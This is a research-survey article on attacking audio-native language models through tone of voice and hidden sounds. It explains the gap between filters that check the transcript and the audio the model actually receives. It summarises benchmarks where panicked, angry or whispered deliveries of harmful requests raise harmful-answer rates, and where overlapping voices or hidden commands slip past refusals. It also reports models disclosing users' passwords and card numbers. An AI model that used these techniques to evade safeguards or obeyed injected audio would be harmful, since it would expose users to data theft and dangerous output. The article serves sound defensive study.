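# Paralinguistic and hidden-sound attacks on audio-native language models

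## What speech carries beyond words, and how a language model receives it

An audio-native language model takes in encoded sound directly, whereas an older cascaded system transcribes speech first and passes only the text to a language model. This difference matters for security. Besides the words, a recording holds the pitch and pace of the voice, hints about who is speaking, and any other sounds in the room. A cascaded system loses nearly all of this extra information in transcription, but an audio-native model receives at least some of it.

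Security researchers want to know whether this extra material can steer a model. Paralinguistic attacks use the way someone speaks, while hidden-sound attacks use sounds that listeners miss or hear only as noise. Developers built many existing safeguards for text, so an attack that doesn't change the words, or contains none, may get past them.

### Pitch, loudness, pace, pauses and tilt

Prosody is the pattern of pitch, loudness, rhythm and pausing across an utterance. *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel et al., 2025) also includes subtler qualities of the voice, such as its resonance. Paralanguage is a broader term for any information in speech other than the words. Some speech scientists divide this information further. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Onda, Fukayama et al., 2025) separates paralinguistic information, which a speaker adds through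 emphasis or mood, from non-linguistic information, such as the size of the speaker's vocal tract or the noise in the room. Security papers mostly don't make this distinction and treat accent, age and emotion together.

Five measurements cover most of what follows.

Fundamental frequency is the rate at which the vocal folds open and close, in hertz, and listeners perceive it as pitch. Adult voices mostly sit between about 100 and 250 Hz, and the movement of this number over time is what people mean by intonation. Intensity is the average power of the signal over a short stretch, expressed in decibels:

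$$L = 10\log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{x[n]^2}{x_{\text{ref}}^2}\right)$$

where $x[n]$ are the samples of the waveform and $x_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference level. Speaking rate is the number of syllables divided by the duration. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (2026) reports a mean of 4.2 syllables per second over 777 recordings of read English. Pauses have a position and a length, and both carry information: *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) finds that pauses and word durations mainly signal where phrases begin and end.

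Spectral tilt, which is less familiar, is the slope at which energy falls from low frequencies to high ones, usually measured in decibels per octave. The slope is steep in a breathy voice and shallow in a shout, which is why a shout still sounds like a shout when played back quietly.

How much of this does a transcript leave out? Yadavalli and colleagues put a number on it. They took a feature $Y$ of an utterance, such as whether it was sarcastic, and estimated how many bits of uncertainty about $Y$ the audio $A$ removes and how many the text $T$ removes. The difference is what only the sound supplies:

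$$I(Y;A\mid T) = I(Y;A) - I(Y;T)$$

The audio carried 0.20 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about whether a line of television comedy was sarcastic. It carried 0.46 bits about emotion in podcasts, sorted into ten categories, and 0.38 bits about whether a sentence was a question. For sarcasm and emotion, this was more than ten times as much information as the text carried. For questions it was only 2.4 times as much, since English word order already marks most of them. These ratios probably overstate the audio's advantage, because each classifier received a single sentence with no surrounding conversation, and the text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But the tenfold gap is large enough that the audio would still carry more information than the text even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

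### One sentence through two systems

A speaker might make this harmless request in an anxious voice, with heavy stress on "Friday": "Could you please move my dentist appointment to Friday morning and let my sister know?" At the reading pace above, its 21 syllables last five seconds.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in April 2026, gives enough figures to trace how an audio-native model takes in that sentence. The system first resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements per second, so five seconds become 80,000 numbers. Resampling removes frequencies above 8,000 Hz, because a sampled signal can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, but it leaves the anxiety and the emphasis intact.

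Next comes the short-time spectrum. The system cuts the signal into overlapping windows 25 milliseconds long (400 samples), with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds (160 samples), and computes the energy at each frequency in each window. In the standard form of the calculation,

$$S(t,k) = \left|\sum_{n=0}^{399} w[n]\,x[160t+n]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}\right|^2$$

where $t$ numbers the windows, $k$ the frequencies, $N$ is the length of the transform and $w$ fades the edges of each window. Five seconds give about 500 windows. Pitch survives this step: even a deep voice at 100 Hz completes two and a half cycles inside one window.

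The system then pools the frequencies into 128 bands on the mel scale, which spaces them roughly as human hearing does, with narrow bands at low frequencies and wide ones at high frequencies. A common formula for the scale is $m = 2595\log_{10}(1+f/700)$, with $f$ in hertz. The result, usually after taking logarithms, is a grid of 500 by 128 numbers. Intensity and tilt are easy to read from it, and pauses show up as blank columns.

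The encoder, a neural network, shortens the grid sixteenfold in time, turning 500 columns into about 31 vectors, one for every 160 milliseconds of sound. The language model receives these vectors.

The transcript of the same sentence is shorter. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (Ye, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.32 text tokens per second in a large collection of English audiobooks, so five seconds of speech is about 17 tokens. The count understates the difference, because each token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, while each audio vector is a long list of continuous numbers.

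In a cascaded system, the speech recogniser usually starts from much the same mel features, and the worry in the voice is still present inside it. That worry is lost when the recogniser outputs characters, though a question mark may remain. If the speaker had whispered the request or laughed through it, the language model would have received the same 17 tokens, provided the recogniser got the words right.

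An audio-native model has no such bottleneck, but it may still lose tone. The Qwen team trained this encoder on 40 million hours of audio paired with text from the company's own speech recognition model. This training rewards the encoder for keeping whatever predicts the words, so it keeps tone only incidentally. The sarcasm and emotion results above suggest that such an encoder can carry tone, since Yadavalli and colleagues built their audio classifiers largely on the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. But they retrained the encoder for each task, so an unmodified one may pass on less.

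### Continuous vectors, discrete tokens, or both

The 31 vectors are an example of continuous input, in which a small network, the adapter or projector, maps encoder outputs into the space the language model uses for words. In discrete input, a tokenizer replaces each stretch of sound with an entry from a fixed list, the codebook, and the language model processes the entry numbers like extra words. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Hybrid designs supply both kinds of input. A survey by Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, calls continuous designs "latent-bridging" and discrete designs "token-native".

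*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a purely discrete model. Its tokenizer emits 40 codes per second from a codebook of 4,096 entries, and the sound enters the model as one flat sequence, exactly as text does. Other tokenizers stack several codebooks by residual vector quantisation. The tokenizer picks the codebook entry nearest to the encoder's vector, subtracts it, then picks the nearest entry to the remainder from a further codebook, and so on:

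$$c_i = \arg\min_k \lVert r_{i-1} - e_{i,k}\rVert,\qquad r_i = r_{i-1} - e_{i,c_i}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original vector, $e_{i,k}$ is entry $k$ of codebook $i$, and $c_i$ is the token for that layer. Mimi, the tokenizer behind the conversational model Moshi, works this way. According to *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025), Mimi produces 12.5 frames per second with eight tokens each, the first trained to hold meaning and the other seven to hold acoustic detail.

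Published rates differ widely. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) compares several continuous encoders, and *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) shows how the rate is calculated for Qwen2-Audio. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model with both a continuous encoder and a tokenizer. Google's developer documentation for Gemini, *Audio understanding*, gives a rate but doesn't describe the encoder.

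| System | Form of audio | Units per second | Five seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, for comparison | text tokens | 3.32 | 17 | Ye and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | continuous | 6.25 | 31 | *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-Omni encoder | continuous | 12.5 | 63 | *Alignment Is All You Need* |
| Qwen2-Audio | continuous | 25 | 125 | *Stride-k Subsampling* |
| Gemini | not specified | 32 | 160 | Google |
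| Apertus 1.5 | discrete | 40 | 200 | *Apertus 1.5* |
| Moshi | discrete, eight layers | 100 | 500 | *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* |
| HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | both | 25 and 25 | 125 and 125 | *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* |

The Qwen-Omni encoders have halved their output rate with each generation, from 25 vectors per second in Qwen2.5-Omni to 6.25 in the latest. One vector now covers about two thirds of a syllable, so only one or two vectors represent a quick rise in pitch.

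Discrete tokens can carry only a limited amount of information. A choice among 4,096 entries carries at most 12 bits, so Apertus 1.5 receives at most 480 bits per second. Mimi's codebooks have 2,048 entries each, which allows 1,100 bits per second. The transcript, with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, cannot exceed 60. Even the lower of the two audio limits is therefore eight times the transcript's, but these figures don't show what the extra capacity carries.

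The Apertus developers scale every recording to the same peak level before tokenising it, which removes information about how loud the speaker was overall. The model can still detect that "Friday" was louder than the words around it, and spectral tilt is also preserved.

*TASTE2* (2026) argues that tokens from speech models such as HuBERT, which favour linguistic content, discard the acoustic detail that expressive speech needs. Onda and colleagues found that earlier studies disagreed on whether these tokens preserve prosody, and attributed this to testing on downstream tasks, where results depend heavily on the rest of the system. They instead altered the pitch or intensity of recordings without changing the words, and counted how many tokens changed. Tokens from models such as HuBERT changed more when the researchers emphasised one word than when they raised the pitch or intensity of the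 whole utterance evenly. This applies equally to attackers and honest speakers.

Ballier, Saloev and colleagues ran a narrower test in November (*Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, 2026). They resynthesised the last syllable of "He arrived on time" in 1,029 versions and tried to recover the settings from Mimi's tokens. They recovered duration 92.3% of the time but pitch only 15.5% of the time. The pitch score is not enough to conclude that Mimi captures almost no pitch information. The pitch settings lay 10 Hz apart between 100 and 490 Hz, about 40 values, so guessing would score around 2.5%, and near misses counted as failures. The duration score may be partly mechanical, as the researchers admit, because a longer syllable takes up more tokens. The test also used only one sentence, which is very little evidence.

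Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* that discrete tokens may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous features keep those cues but give an attacker more to exploit.

### What a transcript-based safeguard inspects

A transcript-based safeguard is a filter or refusal training that evaluates the words of a request and not its sound. For the dentist request, such a filter would check only the fifteen words and the question mark.

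In a cascaded system, a transcript filter is well placed because it examines the same text the language model receives. If $x$ is the recording, $T(x)$ its transcript and $M$ the language model, then the answer is $M(T(x))$, and the recording can influence it only through text that the filter can read. OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Voice agents*, recommends a chained pipeline to those who want to inspect the intermediate text, and suggests running policy checks at that stage, before the text agent responds.

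An audio-native model's answer is $M(E(x))$, where $E$ is the audio encoder. A developer can still transcribe the recording separately and filter the transcript, but the filter then checks $T(x)$ while the model acts on $E(x)$. Two recordings with identical transcripts get the same result from the filter but may get different answers from the model. Most attacks in this field exploit this mismatch. Some products combine the two designs. OpenAI's GPT-Live, for instance, handles the spoken conversation in one model and delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend, which can be an existing text workflow.

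If developers use only typed examples to teach a model to refuse requests, spoken requests reach it as vectors unlike the ones it trained on. Ye and colleagues note that reasoning often degrades when a model works from speech instead of text. Refusal might also degrade, but researchers would need to measure that separately.

An attack may aim at any of three results, and a transcript filter fares differently against each.

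An attacker may speak a forbidden request clearly but alter the mood or voice to weaken the model's refusal. The transcript contains the whole request, so a competent filter that checks it should stop the attack. If the attack works, the model's own refusal has failed.

An attacker may instead use a hidden voice command, which is sound that a machine interprets as speech but that people hear as noise or do not hear at all. A transcript may well show the command, but the wording of commands is often harmless. A homeowner could legitimately say "Unlock the front door," so the text contains nothing for a harmful-content filter to flag.

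Finally, an attack may produce behaviour that doesn't correspond to any words. The attacker might use a perturbation, which is a change to the waveform computed to alter the model's output, or a trained trigger, which is a feature that poisoned training data has linked to some behaviour. The transcript then contains an ordinary sentence, or nothing. Filtering the transcript therefore cannot help, but checking the model's answer or actions still might.

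### Who is attacking, and what they can reach

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get an answer that the model's developers trained it to refuse. The user controls the whole input and doesn't need to hide the attack, since nobody else is listening. An auditory prompt injection comes from a third party, who places an instruction in sound that the model processes for someone else.

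Chen and colleagues describe how much harder the attack is for a third party. The attacker can alter only the audio, does not know what the user will ask about it, and must keep the user from noticing the sound. Their examples include a video that someone uploads for a summary, a participant's audio in an online meeting with an AI note-taker, and a voice message that an agent fetches on its own. The attacker can also gain more. A jailbreak usually yields text that the user wanted, whereas an injection can make an assistant send the user's information to a stranger without producing a single sentence that breaks a content policy. Wang and colleagues attribute the underlying weakness to shared acoustic space, where correctly picking up an instruction does not establish who gave it, whether they were addressing the assistant, or whether they had any right to instruct it.

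An attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers that define the network, can calculate how each small change to a waveform would shift the output, and use those calculations to work towards the desired result. An attacker with access only to outputs has to submit recordings and observe the responses. Keeping a product's weights secret gives it less protection if a closely related model is publicly available. Chen and colleagues assumed access to weights on the grounds that many companies publish their models or close relatives of them. They then used audio prepared on their own machines against commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft.

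### Attack success rates and query budgets

Nearly every result in this field comes as an attack success rate. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, define it over $n$ harmful requests as

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(\tilde{x}_i, M(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the attacked version of request $i$, $M$ is the model, and the judge $J$ returns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. They pair it with the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a system refuses. The second number keeps the first honest, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. The ten open models that they tested refused 17.1% of harmless requests before the researchers added any defence.

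The judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes can make two systems with the same failure rate look different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge grades 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

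The query budget, the number of attempts an attacker is allowed for each request, can distort a comparison far more. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published comparison allowed a new method that many attempts but scored only one output per request for the rival method. The new method scored 89% on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, and the rival scored 31%. They also gave the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat plain harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and newer models may well resist better,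 but the same arithmetic applies to them.

Feng and colleagues found that plainly spoken harmful requests succeeded 7.1% of the time across ten models. When they tried many versions of each request, varying the language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate, and counted a request as successful if any version worked, the figure rose to 45.8%. If every request had the same 7.1% chance on each try, playing the plain recording nine times would produce a slightly higher figure. Some requests would fail however often they were repeated, so repetition would gain less than this calculation suggests. The jump from 7.1% to 45.8% therefore combines the effect of varying the speech with the effect of repeated attempts. To separate them, a tester has to play the unaltered recording as many times as there are altered versions and score both with the same judge.

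## Whether models hear tone and act on it

A model can mishandle tone of voice at three points. The encoder may drop the tone before it reaches the language model. The tone may reach the language model but leave the answer unchanged. Or it may change the answer in a way that doesn't fit what the speaker meant, as when a model mistakes a nervous voice for a sarcastic one. The wrong answer may look the same in each case, but the security consequences differ, because an attacker can't exploit a cue that the encoder drops but can do a lot with one that changes answers when it shouldn't.

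### Words against tone

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a test of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion. In its largest part, actors read emotionally neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in angry, happy or frightened voices, and the models received the transcript, the recording, or both.

Given only the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "neutral" 96.6% of the time, which was correct because the words carried no emotion. Given only the recording, it had to identify the emotion in the voice and scored 34.9%. Adding the transcript to the recording raised Gemini's score to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's from 34.0% to 19.8%. The recording already contained the words, so the transcript added no information and apparently led Qwen to rely less on the voice.

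To judge how poor 34.9% is, the researchers calculated what a model would score if it kept its own mix of answers but dealt them out at random:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the model gives answer $i$, and $q_i$ is how often that answer is correct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this came to 12.8%, so the model was using some information from the voice. On wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs, the models scored between 15.7% and 22.7%, below the 32.6% they would have scored by always naming the most common emotion.

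Some of these errors may occur because the task is hard, since people disagree about tone too. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) asked seven students which of two replies better suited a speaker's tone. The students scored between 54% and 72%, where guessing would give 50%. A score on final answers, such as LISTEN's, also cannot show whether the encoder lost the emotion or the language model did not use it.

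### Finding the cue inside the model

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (August 2026) examined the internals of four open models: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. They used recordings of the same or nearly the same words spoken in different ways. In one set, 72 speakers read lines such as "He is on the lilo" both as a statement and as a question. In others, actors read the same lines in four emotions.

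They began with a probe, a very simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The vector $h$ is the average of the encoder's output to the language model, and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. If such a simple classifier can identify the emotion, the information must be present in an accessible form. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, probes chose the right emotion from four options with 69% to 92% accuracy, which was 28 to 35 percentage points better than the same procedure on an encoder with random weights. So encoders in working models pass tone on, even without the retraining that Yadavalli and colleagues gave theirs. The exception was Phi-4, whose probe scored 42% on one emotion set, no better than with random weights, so its encoder had lost the cue.

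Next they used a logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state to see which answer that state favours. They measured how often a randomly chosen question ranked as more question-like than a randomly chosen statement, and did the same for each emotion. An uninformative signal would score 0.5. The score was between 0.81 and 1.00 in eight of eleven pairings of model and test set.

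Finally they compared this internal signal with what the models answered. They measured recall, the share of clips of a given kind that a model labels correctly, under three conditions: a bare transcript, the audio, and a transcript with the cue written in, such as "(asking a question)". The share of the possible gain that audio delivered was

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{audio}} - R_{\text{transcript}}}{R_{\text{written cue}} - R_{\text{transcript}}}$$

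For questions, recovery was 30% to 36% in three of the models. In DeSTA2.5-Audio it was zero because the model answered "statement" to every clip, although its internal states separated questions from statements perfectly. Peng and Nuchged classed seven of the eleven pairings as underuse, meaning the model represented the cue correctly but its answers only partly reflected it. Underuse isn't inevitable, since Audio Flamingo 3 recovered 92% on one emotion set.

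The evidence is stronger for emotion than for questions. In models other than DeSTA2.5-Audio, the internal states carried only 0.23 to 0.41 of a possible 1 bit of information about whether a clip was a question, and the margin of error for Audio Flamingo 3 includes zero. For emotion, the strongest states carried 1.75 of a possible 2 bits.

A probe can find information that the model itself never uses, so Peng and Nuchged also edited the internal state directly. They took the average state for angry clips, $\mu^+$, and for neutral clips, $\mu^-$, and added the difference to the state just before the model answered:

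$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Raising $\alpha$ increased the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni labelled angry from 36.6% to 100%. The edit shifted the odds in the expected direction for all eighteen combinations of model and contrast. Swapping in the internal state from a real recording with the opposite tone did the same. The signal therefore contributes to the answer, but normally with too little weight.

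However, the edit made the models more likely to answer "angry" regardless of how the speaker sounded, without making them better at recognizing tone. When the edit was strong enough, the models also labeled some neutral clips as angry.

### A hesitant yes

An assistant more often has to decide what to do next than to name an emotion. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 scenarios for *Hear2Act* in which a simulated customer has needs that the opening request leaves out. For example, a customer asks for a cheap flight but doesn't mention preferring to travel by day. When the assistant suggests a night flight, the customer says "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. An assistant that notices the hesitation should ask another question before booking.

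In July 2026, Qwen2.5-Omni could tell from such clips whether the customer was satisfied with 85% accuracy, compared with 92% for people. But averaged over Qwen2.5-Omni and the older Qwen2-Audio, adding the audio to the transcript only raised the share of conversations in which the models chose the best option from 14.3% to 15.1%. When the models first wrote down whether the customer seemed satisfied, and then chose using that note and the transcript, the share rose to 39.6%, close to the 40.5% they reached with a note that was always correct.

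Part of that gain probably has little to do with hearing. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues gave text models a note that always said the customer was unsatisfied. Success still rose from 34.8% to 53.3%, presumably because the note discouraged the models from settling too early. Correct notes raised it to 68.1%, so accurate information about tone also mattered.

### VoxSafeBench

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to safety, fairness and privacy, with 26,372 test items in English and Chinese. In 10,124 of them, the words are harmless and the right answer depends on the sound. For instance, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home.

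To make sure that the words alone gave no reason for caution, the researchers had a text model flag any transcript that a careful assistant might refuse or hedge on. A human reviewer then confirmed that an adult in a quiet room could expect a straight answer. Every test also opened with a reminder that the speaker, the delivery and the background might matter, without saying which cue was present. Ordinary users give no such reminder, so the models may do worse in practice.

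For most of the open-ended items, a response earned credit only if it named the cue and then either warned the user or declined. As a control, the researchers wrote the cue into the text, for example "The speaker is a child", gave it to three text models, and took the safest result. This control reached 92.5% on child-voice items. Gemini-3-Pro, working from audio, showed awareness of the child in 39.5%. GPT-4o-Audio answered all 400 items as if an adult had asked.

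Taking the safest of three models sets a demanding standard, so it is fairer to compare Gemini-3-Pro with itself. The table gives its results in percent, and "recognises" means that it identified the cue when asked directly.

| Cue | Recognises | Responds to audio | Responds to written cue | Best written-cue result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 | 92.5 |
| Angry voice | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 | 88.8 |
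| Slurred speech | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Child in the background | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 99.5 |
| Extremist or sexual audio in the background | – | 50.9 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Unsuitable scene (accuracy) | 55.5 | 66.3 | 89.0 | 100.0 |
| Bystanders within earshot | 91.5 | 94.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

For a child's voice, the model usually recognised the cue and responded well to the written version, but failed on most of the audio. This is underuse again, in a much larger model than those whose internals Peng and Nuchged examined. The gap was wider in Qwen3-Omni, which recognised the child in 90.0% of clips but responded appropriately in 0.5%. The recognition scores may somewhat overstate what the models can hear. Kimi-Audio scored 1.3% on the same two-way question, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that nearly all the clips contained a child. A model that tended to answer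 "child" would then score well regardless of the audio.

Anger is different because Gemini-3-Pro responded as expected to only 32.0% of items even when the text stated that the speaker was angry. The researchers conclude that the model has not learned that it should calm the speaker down. It is also debatable whether an angry voice should change the advice someone gets about a kitchen knife.

Most of the speech was synthetic. Three adults recorded the scripts for several of the tests to check whether this affected the results, and average scores changed by at most 3.2 points. They did not re-record the child-voice or slurred-speech items, so the 39.5% figure comes from synthetic child voices, though annotators recognised the speaker as a child in 98.5% of the clips they reviewed.

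An overall score combines all 22 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' scores ranged from 23.7 for Mimo-Audio to 47.1 for Gemini-3-Pro. GPT-4o-Audio has no overall score because OpenAI withdrew it before the researchers finished.

### Overlapping voices and plainly harmful requests

VoxSafeBench also tests models on audio in which a quieter voice speaks underneath the main one. For example, the main voice asks about the weekend weather while the quieter voice asks how to pick a lock. The model should answer the first question and ignore or refuse the second.

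Between 4.7% and 15.2% of these clips produced an unsafe answer, depending on the model and language. The researchers then asked each hidden question on its own. For 46.8% to 81.6% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model tested, the model handled the same question safely. The researchers treat these unsafe answers as caused by the overlap.

These conversion rates are shares of only 27 to 77 unsafe answers per model. For Gemini-3-Pro, about 9% of clips produced an unsafe answer and 62% of those were conversions, so the overlap turned a refusal into an unsafe answer in roughly 6% of clips.

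When the words themselves were clearly harmful, switching from text to speech made little difference. In English, Qwen3-Omni refused 98.0% of typed harmful requests and 98.2% of spoken ones, and Kimi-Audio refused 99.4% and 98.5%. But Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in speech, 92.1% against 82.5%. Varying the speakers, accents, emotions and background sounds also made little difference, with the largest drop from clean to varied speech being 3.4 points for any model in either language.

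Other safeguards transferred poorly from text to speech. Gemini-3-Pro disclosed secrets such as card numbers and passwords in response to 23.9% of typed requests to repeat, format or save them, and 77.7% of clearly spoken ones. A good refusal rate on obviously harmful speech therefore doesn't show that a model's other text-trained safeguards also work on speech.

### Tone that moves answers the wrong way

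So far, models have mostly failed by paying too little attention to tone, but in sarcasm detection they can pay it too much. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni on lines from English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy. Adding the audio to the transcript made Qwen3-Omni more likely to call any line sarcastic, whether or not it was. Sincere lines wrongly called sarcastic rose by 9.8% of all English clips and 8.6% of all Chinese ones. The researchers say that audio did not improve the detection of real sarcasm, but by their own figures the sarcastic lines that Qwen3-Omni missed fell by 7.5% of all English clips and 9.7% of all Chinese ones.

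The sincere lines that the models mistook for sarcasm tended to have higher pitch and irregular pauses. Real sarcasm in the English clips had lower pitch than sincere speech, so the models were relying on a stereotype of expressive speech that was wrong about pitch.

Chen, Wei and colleagues took sincere lines that the models had classified correctly and changed only the pitch and pauses, keeping both within the range of the natural recordings. The models called 33.55% to 60.53% of the edited English lines sarcastic, and 19.35% to 40.65% of the Chinese ones. The highest rate came from Qwen3-Omni when it received the transcript with audio filtered to remove the words. The same edits affected Gemini 3 Flash Preview less, changing 4.7% to 17.1% of its correct answers.

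Making the misleading lines sound more like ordinary sincere ones corrected 29.5% to 56.3% of the errors, which supports the researchers' explanation. But both experiments started from clips whose answers could change in only one direction, so some of the changed answers may come from a general sensitivity to edited audio.

VoxSafeBench has a similar result for decisions about people. Two speakers read identical scripts, one calmly and one emotionally, and the model chose the more competent. The score is

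$$\text{net bias} = \frac{N_{\text{stereotype}} - N_{\text{opposite}}}{N_{\text{stereotype}} + N_{\text{opposite}} + N_{\text{neutral}}} \times 100\%$$

where the stereotype favours the calm speaker. Gemini-3-Pro scored +35.8 when the question was in English and −41.4 when it was in Chinese, with the same recordings. Tone clearly affected these choices, but a sound understanding of the speakers would not reverse with the language of the question. The format exaggerates such bias to some degree, because it pressed models to choose. Across the models and contrasts, an explicit neutral option cut the average net bias from 14.5 to 8.9.

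### How a cue can be underused and still change a refusal

A model can ignore a frightened or angry voice when it matters and still be swayed by one when it doesn't, because tests of understanding and attacks measure different things. Tests of understanding measure whether tone changes the answer enough and in the right direction. An attacker only needs tone to make the model somewhat more compliant, even if the model couldn't say what the tone meant.

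A simplified model of refusal makes this concrete. Let $p$ be the probability that a model refuses, $a$ the contribution of the words, $t$ the strength of some vocal cue, and $c$ the weight that the model gives it:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + ct$$

Underuse means that $c$ is small, but an attack requires only that $c$ isn't zero. Suppose a change of voice lowers the left-hand side by 1. Peng and Nuchged moved Qwen2.5-Omni about that much by swapping in a state from a recording with the opposite emotion, though they measured answers about emotion, not refusals. For a request that the model refuses 99% of the time, the refusal rate would drop to 97.3%, a change few tests would detect. For a borderline request, it would drop from 60% to 36%.

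Even the first change helps an attacker who can make many queries. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 39% to about 74%.

The causal edit in *Represented but Ignored* shows that this kind of influence is possible, because it made one answer more likely whether or not that answer was right. The sarcasm experiment shows something similar with ordinary changes to the audio. VoxSafeBench's awareness score would mostly miss such an effect, because it credits a response only for naming the cue. Kimi-Audio, for example, directly answered only 17.5% of the angry speakers and showed awareness of the anger in 1.3% of cases. Its other responses were broken, off-topic or generic, or were cautious without mentioning the anger. The awareness score alone can't show whether the anger changed those responses.

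The steady refusal rates for plainly harmful speech don't rule out an effect of tone either, because an average can hide changes that cancel out. Gemini-3-Pro refused 92.1% of harmful English requests in clean speech and 92.3% in varied speech. If the same requests got through both times, about 8% got through in at least one version. If different requests got through each time, the figure would be nearly 16%. This combined figure matters because an attacker who can choose the voice needs only one version to get through. Measuring it requires experiments that keep each harmful request's words fixed while changing the delivery. Training models to use tone could help them adapt their responses when they recognise a child's voice, but it might also increase $c$, and with it the influence of a well-chosen voice on refusals.

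## The same words in a different delivery

In the PJ-Break experiment, published in July 2026 as *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li kept the words of harmful requests the same, changed the delivery, and counted the harmful answers. They mainly tested Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-native model from 2024, and ran a smaller test on GPT-4o's audio preview.

They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of test requests, and used a commercial speech synthesiser to record each one in six deliveries. They set every recording to the same average loudness so that a panicked voice could not succeed just by being louder. They then dropped five requests, which left 95. Three had a transcript that differed from the script in at least 5% of its words, one had poor audio, and one was a duplicate.

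An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges classified it as harmful and it had more than 50 tokens of substantive content. On a sample of 200 answers, the automatic verdict agreed with human labellers about as well as the labellers agreed with each other.

| Delivery | Harmful answers, of 95 | Share | Variation in pitch, against neutral | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
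| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% | 1.0 | 150 |
| Panic | 38 | 40.0% | 2.4 | 185 |
| Anger | 35 | 36.8% | 1.8 | 175 |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% | 1.1 | 235 |
| Commanding | 29 | 30.5% | 0.9 | 140 |
| Whisper | 28 | 29.5% | 0.4 | 120 |
| Any of the six | 44 | 46.3% | – | – |

Every row except the last gives the attacker one attempt per request, so the neutral and panicked voices can be compared directly. The neutral voice worked on 4 requests and the panicked voice on 38. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million tests, even if the four requests that worked in a neutral voice had all failed in a panicked one.

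The drop from 96% resistance to 60% is also large compared with the effects in the previous section. In the simplified model of refusal given there, it lowers the log-odds by about 2.7, compared with roughly 1 for Peng and Nuchged's swap of internal states.

### Six deliveries, mostly the same requests

If each delivery succeeded or failed independently of the others, the share of requests with at least one success would be one minus the product of the failure rates:

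$$1-\prod_{d=1}^{6}\left(1-\frac{s_d}{95}\right) = 1-\frac{91\cdot 57\cdot 60\cdot 63\cdot 66\cdot 67}{95^6}\approx 0.88$$

Here $s_d$ is the number of successes for delivery $d$. If the deliveries succeeded independently, they would break about 84 requests. Qian and Li observed only 44, so the deliveries largely succeeded on the same requests.

The overlap must be almost complete for five of the six deliveries. The neutral, panicked, angry, fast and whispered recordings all used one synthetic voice, and together they succeeded on 40 requests. The panicked recordings alone succeeded on 38 of those. So at least 26 of the 28 requests that worked in a whisper also worked in a panicked voice, although the two sound nearly opposite. The other five deliveries together succeeded on only 6 of the 57 requests where the panicked recording failed.

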